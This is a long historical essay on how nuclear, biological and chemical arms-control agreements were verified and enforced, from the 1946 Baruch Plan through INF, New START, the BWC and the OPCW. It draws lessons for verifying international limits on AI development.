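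Two weeks after the speech, Doyle (1946) advised Acheson in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* that it seemed unwise to take up enforcement at that stage. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who praised the speech in public were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". By November, according to Acheson, one of Baruch's own team was sick of the penalties and the veto, and his staff were looking for a way out by reading the UN Charter's article on self-defence as creating an obligation, as well as a right, to respond to a violation.

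Acheson seems to have been right about the case that mattered most, since a vote without a veto would not have made any government fight the Soviet Union. The no-veto clause might have helped a little with hesitant governments, because a formal finding would have made it harder for them to pretend nothing had happened. But Hancock's worry applied just as much to the original report, in which everything after the warning depended on the same governments being willing to act. Removing the veto would also have required a great power to agree in advance to its own punishment. The Iran agreement of 2015 later dealt with the veto differently, through snapback.

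### Gromyko's reversed order

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, describes the draft treaty. Governments would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing stocks within three months. Within six months they would pass national laws with severe penalties for violations. A second proposal would cover the control of peaceful atomic energy.

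National laws could punish an engineer who built a bomb against his government's wishes, but not a government that had ordered one. Acheson had this difficulty in mind when he contrasted atomic energy with the opium trade, where the violators are individuals. Gromyko replied to such criticism in July. According to *Atomic Energy*, a press report of 31 July, he said that the Security Council would take international action and could impose sanctions. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto in the Council, so it could have blocked sanctions against itself or any state it chose to protect.

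The two plans also differed in who would take the first risk. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, long before any international body could have surveyed the world's uranium. Under the American plan, foreign geologists would have travelled through the Soviet Union in the first stage, while the United States still had its bombs, its plants and the people who knew how to run them. Each government wanted the other to give up its main protection first, which for the Americans was the bomb and for the Soviets was secrecy.

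Soviet diplomats later moved some way towards inspection. In the autumn of 1946 Stalin said publicly that he was willing to accept international control. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty to create an International Control Commission, whose staff would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants. In 1948 it offered to bring the ban and the control treaty into force at the same time. But governments would still have owned the plants, and the Soviet Union still insisted on a veto in the Security Council. The proposal was roughly the system that the American consultants had rejected in March 1946, with inspectors checking national plants and no reliable response to what they found.

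### The vote of December 1946

The UN commission spent the summer and autumn on these proposals without bringing them much closer together. A committee of scientists studied whether control was technically feasible and reported in the autumn. Acheson thought their report could begin a practical inquiry of one to three months. The inquiry would cover mining, the production of bomb material and the use of that material in turn, and what would follow at each step from national control, international control or no control. He hoped this might show whether the two sides could reconcile any of their differences.

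Baruch wanted a vote, but Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on. Acheson said he had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position. Herbert Marks, a State Department official who had worked with the consultants, argued for forcing the issue because he saw no Soviet willingness to consider international control with adequate safeguards. The officials agreed to let Baruch have his vote, but they wanted to treat it as a review of progress. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946) records that Acheson agreed a few days later that the commission should begin with the fundamentals of control, because he saw no advantage in taking the easy questions first.

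A Mexican amendment to the draft report, in the papers of the United Nations (1946), provided that no government could use a veto to stop the Authority from carrying out its duties under the treaty. It would have prevented governments from blocking surveys or inspections before anyone had found a violation, whereas Baruch's clause concerned punishment afterwards. This arguably made the amendment more useful than Baruch's clause for a plan based on early warning.

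On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated his objection to the loss of the veto and said the plan violated the UN Charter, according to the account by Peter Kihss of the *New York Herald Tribune* in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

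The talks continued for almost three years. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows them through a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Governments suspended the talks that November.

### Why the talks failed

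Baruch's veto clause gave the Soviet Union an easy ground for refusal, but the Soviet Union had others. Gromyko objected to the clause throughout, and on 24 July he also said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals either as a whole or in separate parts. That ruled out international ownership and free access for the Authority's staff as well. Oppenheimer had also judged the scheme incompatible with the Soviet system ten weeks before Baruch announced the clause.

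The two sides disagreed more deeply about the order of disarmament. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans insisted on an agreement on control before any cut in their arsenal, the Soviets wanted a ban before meaningful negotiations, and neither side moved in the six months after Baruch's speech. But timing does not seem to have been the main dispute. When the Soviets offered in 1948 to start the ban and control treaties together, serious bargaining did not follow, because the two sides still disagreed about who would own the plants and who could enter them.

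The American monopoly made each side less willing to take the first risk. The United States could safely let the talks fail because it would still have the bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb work, or hide it from a growing number of foreign geologists and engineers, while its rival stayed armed for years. The consultants recognized this problem and wrote that countries which feared the United States could feel more secure only as the Authority set up similar plants on their territory, but their plan scheduled those plants after the survey of raw materials.

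Soviet secrecy and Stalin's decision to build a bomb, at least together, seem to best explain why the Soviet Union rejected the American plan. In a closed police state, surveyors with free access would have seen much more than uranium deposits. Stalin had also sped up the Soviet bomb project after the United States used the weapon in August 1945, months before the American consultants started work. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This does not prove that he would have refused every offer, since a leader who expects to be cheated will negotiate while building a bomb, and the American monopoly gave Stalin good reason to do both.

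Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the plans' failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They point to growing mistrust since early 1945, conflicting interests around the world, and an American administration that by mid-1946 had given up whatever hope it had. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, which is a reason for caution about any explanation based on what Stalin wanted.

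If they are right, removing one obstacle, such as the veto clause, would probably not have saved the plan. The episode offers little evidence about which design would have worked in practice, since none of them was ever tried. It does show how hard it was to get rivals to accept a strict design. The features that made cheating easy to recognise, such as foreign ownership and unrestricted surveys, were among the hardest for the Soviet Union to accept.

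### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the period for lessons about powerful new technologies, including AI. They note that with both atomic technology and AI, people recognised early that the technology might be extremely dangerous, the underlying science was complex and changing fast, and states were competing over it. One lesson they draw is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy. In 1946 the American government offered, at least on paper, to hand its atomic plants to an international body. Another lesson is that such support may be shallow or cynical, because people back the same plan for different reasons. A government that proposes joint control of AI might intend to carry it out, or might mainly want its rival to be seen refusing.

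Zaidi and Dafoe also stress the influence of technical experts, who can shape a policy but need political skill to see it through. This fits the American side well, where the consultants produced the central idea in seven weeks but lost control of it when Baruch took over. Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymaking in the period as "muddling through", hindered by secrecy and domestic politics.

The differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between early atomic technology and AI are at least as important as the similarities. Governments owned early atomic technology, but private companies develop most AI. Atomic energy had little proven economic value in 1946, whereas AI is already used across the economy. People had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the risks of AI are harder to picture and depend more on theory. Zaidi and Dafoe also think atomic developments are easier to verify. Some differences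 favour the control of AI. In 2021 they judged that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less completely opposed. They caution that the attempt at atomic control is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

The 1946 plan depended on controlling uranium, without which nobody could make a bomb. Specialised chips might play a similar part in AI. But uranium had hardly any other commercial use at the time, so an international monopoly would have disrupted little ordinary business, whereas AI chips are already widely used for legitimate purposes. An authority that owned all of them would take over a major industry, and if it owned only some, inspectors would still have to find out what the others were being used for.

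Spreading facilities among rivals may also work less well for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau. In the earlier example, a government that seized its atomic plants had the bomb to itself for two months before its rivals could restore a rough balance. If rivals had matching AI data centres and one government seized those on its soil, a two-month lead might keep growing. The proposals for joint AI laboratories would have to deal with this problem. They would also have to deal with the secret copying of a model's weights, a form of seizure that the planners of 1946 did not face and that might give other governments no warning.

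## American–Soviet missile treaties: inspection between equals

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to let foreign geologists survey its territory, and Acheson warned that enforcing a treaty against a great power would mean war. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither could punish the other without risking its own destruction. Even so, for most of the next 54 years they kept to some agreed limit on their nuclear missiles.

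### Counting silos from orbit

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites, later reduced to one, for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Nixon's administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time in the ABM talks.

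Neither agreement let either side send inspectors into the other's country. Each side relied on national technical means, mainly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A joint commission met to discuss doubts about compliance.

The negotiators capped launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count launchers. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and takes months to dig, while a missile can be hidden in a shed. In 1964 the United States had proposed a similar freeze with inspectors on the ground, but the talks failed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the different outcome in 1972 mainly to better satellites.

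The limit was easy to check but was a poor measure of the danger. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s without any extra silos.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland might help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but from 1984 the Reagan administration called it a violation.

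The United States stayed in the treaty and kept complaining about the radar. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of Congress tour the unfinished building. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty, and workers began to take it down before it had operated.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The six years between the radar's discovery and the Soviet admission fit that description. But waiting did the United States little harm, because the radar was years from completion and of limited use without a nationwide system of interceptors, which the Soviet Union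 did not build.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful for tracking the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, because it travelled on a vehicle that could move at night and hide. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. When deployment began in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, but it returned in 1985.

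The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* sets out how the two sides would check the ban.

The two countries began by exchanging data on every missile, launcher and base. The entry for the Soviet base at Postavy, for example, gives its position to the nearest second of latitude and longitude and lists nine SS-20s and nine launchers. The countries updated the data every six months and reported each movement of a missile between sites. Until it was destroyed, a missile could be only at a listed site, in a listed deployment area or on a reported journey. If satellite images showed one anywhere else, that was a violation in itself.

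Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the initial figures, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A short-notice inspection worked like this:

- The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying where it would go.
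- Between 4 and 24 hours after its expected arrival in the country, the team named the site.
- Within an hour the host had to stop any missile, launcher or related equipment from leaving the site.
- The host had to get the team there within nine hours of the time set for naming the site, and the team could then search for up to 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed.

The treaty also provided for permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. At Votkinsk in Russia, workers assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked like that of the SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. To help satellites tell the SS-25 from the SS-20, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union, six times a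 year, to open the roofs at an SS-25 base. The Soviet Union was to open them within six hours of the request and leave the missiles on display until twelve hours after the request.

By the June 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 as American and 1,846 as Soviet.

The inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites, so finding a secret base still depended on satellites and spies. Their right to inspect lasted only 13 years, although the ban was permanent. The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* notes that all inspections under the treaty ended on 1 June 2001.

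### Why inspection agreements are rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why states sign so few agreements like this one, when an arms race costs both sides a great deal. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors see everything, so that fear alone does not explain why agreements are rare. They argue that inspection may also show the rival where and how to attack, or how weak the inspected state is. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reassure one side, but not so much that it endangers the other.

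In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other offers it better terms for not doing so. Let λ be the chance that one round of secret work produces a finished weapon, k the cost of that work, and W the gain from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished. Let S be what the two states together save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, and τ the chance that the other side notices work that has not yet succeeded. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, an agreement can deter secret cheating only when

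[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

The left side is the most the cheat could be made to forfeit, multiplied by the chance of forfeiting it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 2, W is 100 and S is 20. The right side is then 8, and τ must be at least one third. If satellites alone can detect a third of attempts to cheat, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors, as in 1972. If satellites detect only a fifth, inspectors have to raise the share to a third.

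There is also an upper limit on inspection. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking, or by racing ahead with what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. Suppose this happens once τ exceeds one half. Any level of inspection that puts τ between a third and a half would then work. But if the weapon were twice as valuable, with W at 200, τ would have to be at least 0.89, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

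If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the upper limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because near-perfect monitoring would leave the other side no worse prepared than if it had never signed. This assumes that a government responds to a violation as quickly under a treaty as without one, which Iklé and the modern sceptics doubt.

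Their historical evidence includes the years between the world wars, when the naval powers limited large warships without any inspection, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard. These powers failed to limit armies and air forces, where factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use. Britain opposed the inspections this would have required, partly because its stocks of war material were so low. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing British promises of protection if it learned of the shortage. Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help his enemies overthrow him.

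The United States and the Soviet Union tried twice to reach an agreement in the INF talks. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have opened American stealth and radar plants to Soviet inspectors. In the second round the Americans proposed more limited inspections and permanent monitoring of a single factory. Soviet political leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

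By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, but they studied only a small number of cases, and the INF Treaty has another plausible explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, so inspection may have looked safer to the Soviet Union because its leader had changed. Vaynman has since given political change a larger role. Her 2026 book examines how leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

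### Letting inspectors see less

If inspections reveal too much, negotiators can try to limit what inspectors learn without making cheating easier. Under one approach, which diplomats call managed access, inspectors may enter a site under rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets.

The INF Treaty limited what inspectors could see, largely by size. They could look inside a building or container only if it was big enough to hold a banned item. If they found a large covered object in a vehicle leaving Votkinsk, the Soviet side had to show that the object was not a banned missile but did not have to say what it was. During most inspections, only the host could take photographs. It used the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print.

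Another approach is to measure only what is needed to check compliance. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had second stages of different sizes, so the Americans developed a scanner for Votkinsk that could distinguish the missiles through the closed canister without revealing the SS-25's design. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

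The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which entered into force in 2011, applied similar methods to nuclear warheads. It limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Every missile had its own identification number. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, sending more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

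Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the host opened its nose. The objects inside were covered so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their shape. If the host said that an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

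American and Russian scientists have worked on detectors that measure a warhead in detail but display only a green or red light. The difficulty is deciding who builds the device. The inspectors may suspect that a detector built by the host always shows green, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspectors secretly records the measurements. Researchers who want to verify limits on AI face the same difficulty with privacy-preserving checks on data centres.

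### Detection in time to respond

None of these methods could catch every violation, and American officials did not require that. They judged treaties by a standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that this meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit of the violation.

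Suppose two countries may each deploy 1,550 warheads, and one secretly adds 20. The other can still destroy it in a retaliatory strike, so the extra warheads achieve almost nothing. An extra 1,000 might matter, but a country would need years to deploy them and would probably be noticed well before it finished. If the limit were zero, however, 20 hidden warheads could be decisive. Coe and Vaynman likewise note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

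Large arsenals therefore kept the gain from small violations low, which made the limits easier to enforce. The main sanction was the threat that the other side would match the violation or withdraw from the treaty. Governments are more likely to carry out this threat than to impose economic sanctions, because the weapons they build in response also protect them. Matching leaves a cheat worse off than before if the resulting arms race harms it at all, though Iklé thought otherwise. If a state would gain 2 from a secret build-up and lose 6 from the resulting race, the formula from the earlier section gives a threshold of 2/8, so a one-in-four chance of detection and matching would be enough to deter it. Plan A, a proposed AI pause between the United States and China, relies on a similar threat to resume the race.

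### The 9M729 missile

The threat of matching did not work against Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States said publicly in July 2014 that Russia had violated its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a banned ground-launched cruise missile. The United States repeated the finding every year until 2018. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

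The inspectors had left 13 years earlier, so the finding depended on American intelligence. The treaty complicated the evidence by allowing tests of sea-launched and air-launched cruise missiles from fixed test launchers on land. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might have looked lawful on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range. The United States did not publish its evidence, and for several years did not name the missile.

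The United States responded slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), meetings of the treaty's Special Verification Commission failed to resolve the dispute, and the United States considered matching missiles to pressure Russia. In December 2017 it announced research on such a missile and sanctions on Russian companies. By the end of 2018, American officials said, Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile.

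The delay was perhaps tolerable by Nitze's standard, because the United States had plenty of missiles on ships and aircraft, and a few Russian battalions did not change the nuclear balance. But the United States failed to reverse the violation after detecting it, and withdrawal freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it wanted.

Russia may also have had more to gain from cheating than the Soviet Union did in 1987. The treaty did not bind China or several other Asian countries with missiles of this range, and Russian leaders had complained about this for years. China's missiles also gave the United States a reason to leave, so its withdrawal was only partly a punishment. A treaty between two rivals can lose its value to both when a third country becomes stronger.

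### The end of New START

Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. The two sides stopped visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, including data exchanges and inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin made resumption conditional on the end of American support for Ukraine and on bringing France and Britain into arms control talks, but said that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

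For the next three years the two countries were roughly back where they had been in 1972, checking numerical limits mainly by satellite. Warheads inside a missile's nose are much harder to count from orbit than silos. An American compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. That would not be a militarily significant violation, but the report's uncertainty shows how much information the inspections had provided.

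In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" the same day. On 6 February, according to RFE/RL, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate.

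The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month. Better inspection methods would probably not have changed this. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that it is worth asking how to enforce a deal only once both sides are willing to make one.

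## The biological and chemical weapons conventions: one without inspectors, one with

A vat that grows bacteria can produce either vaccine or anthrax, and a chemical plant can make pesticide or nerve gas, whereas a missile silo has only one use. To check a ban on biological or chemical weapons, inspectors would therefore have to look inside ordinary laboratories and factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate and allows challenge inspections.

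### A ban without inspectors

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes. They may keep them for medicine or defence, in amounts that fit those uses, so a violation often depends on what a government intends. The convention has 189 parties, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), and they regularly exchange information only through voluntary annual declarations. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

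The negotiators accepted a biological weapons convention without inspectors partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory and partly because the United States thought it had little to lose. President Nixon had already given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs unreliable on a battlefield and thought that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack.

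The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines, vaccines and pesticides. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise.

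### How the Soviet programme came to light

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and publicly voiced its suspicions, but it could not send anyone to look. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed any Security Council investigation. Some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

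One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, was able to take a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line.

The outside world learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments kept his account secret and pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, because they did not want to weaken him while negotiating the end of the Cold War. Iklé had predicted this hesitation in 1961. In January 1991 Gorbachev let American and British experts visit four sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand, but the visitors still saw equipment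 that made little sense for civilian work, including a chamber for explosive tests.

Soviet experts toured American sites in return. One of them, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, had believed that the United States also had a secret programme. He later wrote that the disused plants he saw convinced him otherwise, and he moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. In its compliance reports, the United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

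### Why the inspection protocol failed

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the convention. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and an international body could have investigated suspected violations at short notice.

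The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would not catch violators and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

The first objection has some merit, because the innocent explanation for a suspicious finding is often true. False alarms would probably be common, and a follow-up visit would resolve fewer of them than it would with uranium, because the second team would see the same ambiguous equipment.

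Supporters replied that visits would make a large programme much harder to disguise. The 1991 visits support this claim, since a few days at each site raised serious doubts about Biopreparat even though its staff had prepared. Random visits would probably have done little against a small laboratory.

The second objection was about what inspectors might learn. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment to test whether its intelligence agencies could detect one. American officials said this was defensive work that the convention allowed, but an inspector might well have taken it for a violation. The American drug industry also opposed random visits because it feared they would expose its trade secrets.

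The talks collapsed, and the parties did not seriously take up verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August 2026 session. By the second morning, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of a final report's text, but that agreement lapses if they fail to adopt the whole report. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block the report.

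The August session ended with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left, 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. The group's chair warned that if the 2027 conference merely starts another process, the parties may not be able to carry out its results until the next conference, in 2032.

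Governments have no agreed way to settle accusations. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, the first formal complaint under the convention. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's own Security Council, accused the United States of breaching the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documentary evidence. The convention has no inspectors, so no neutral body can clear the United States of a false charge.

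### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention required every party to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that had made them, and to destroy both under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections. Its inspectors also visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals suitable for weapons. Almost 5,000 of these plants are open to inspection, and inspectors make about 240 visits in a normal year.

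Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons agents, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. Both missed the original 2007 deadline and an extended deadline of April 2012. By then, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia a little over 60 per cent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

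Neither country seems to have been trying to keep a useful arsenal. American communities had fought plans to burn nerve agents near their homes, and federal law prevented the army from moving the weapons to other states. Russia was short of money, and the United States, Germany and others paid for part of its destruction programme. In 2011 the other parties decided to demand detailed plans and progress reports instead of imposing a penalty, with only Iran voting against.

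The Chemical Weapons Convention allows increasingly serious responses to deliberate violations. Its members can ask a country to correct the problem by a deadline, and suspend some of its rights if it doesn't. If a violation seriously damages the convention's purpose, they can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions. They can take the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

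Challenge inspections were meant to catch violations at undeclared sites. The accused state cannot refuse one, although the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. The state must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Once they arrive, it has 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site and 108 hours to begin letting them in. It may cover from view any equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

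In more than 29 years, no party is known to have requested a challenge inspection. American officials have accused Iran and Russia of violations without requesting one. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in England in 2018 with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was but did not request a challenge inspection of Russian laboratories.

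An accuser may hold back because it might have to reveal how it learned about the site, because the accused might demand an inspection in return, and because a search that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused. Routine inspections avoid this problem because the OPCW selects the plants, so nobody has to make an accusation. In the inspection game described earlier, deterrence depended on the inspector committing to a rate of inspection. Challenge inspections have no such rate, so a violator may reasonably think it has almost no chance of facing one. A draft AI treaty would permit challenge inspections of data centres, which could face the same difficulty.

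### Why chemical weapons are easier to inspect

Jane Vaynman, whose work on monitoring with Andrew Coe appeared in the previous section, later studied technologies with both military and civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), she and Tristan Volpe argue that having both uses does not by itself prevent arms control. They say the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to reveal other secrets when the technology is widely used. Limits are hardest to agree on when both are true, because the access needed to detect cheating is then too dangerous to grant.

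Biology comes close to the worst case for inspection. Medical and weapons programs can use the same vats, freezers and trained staff. A government can also grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample, so it does not need a stockpile that inspectors could count. Drug companies, meanwhile, regard their strains and methods as valuable secrets.

Chemical weapons are easier to tell apart from civilian products. An army needs many tonnes of them, loaded into shells or bombs that have no peaceful use, and they leave lasting traces. In August 2025, for example, OPCW inspectors in Syria took samples from decaying buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. The chemical industry is as much a part of the civilian economy as the drug industry, but American chemical companies helped design inspections that protected their secrets, and they supported the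 convention.

The distinction can still fail, as it did when the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on civilians. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that towns use to treat water, and a party to the convention has to declare chlorine only if the party intends to use it as a weapon.

AI appears closer to biological than to chemical weapons on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures. A data centre can run permitted or forbidden workloads on the same chips, and its owners use those chips for confidential commercial work.

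### Syria

In August 2013 a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, President Bashar al-Assad averted the strikes by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreeing to give up his arsenal (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). He declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed.

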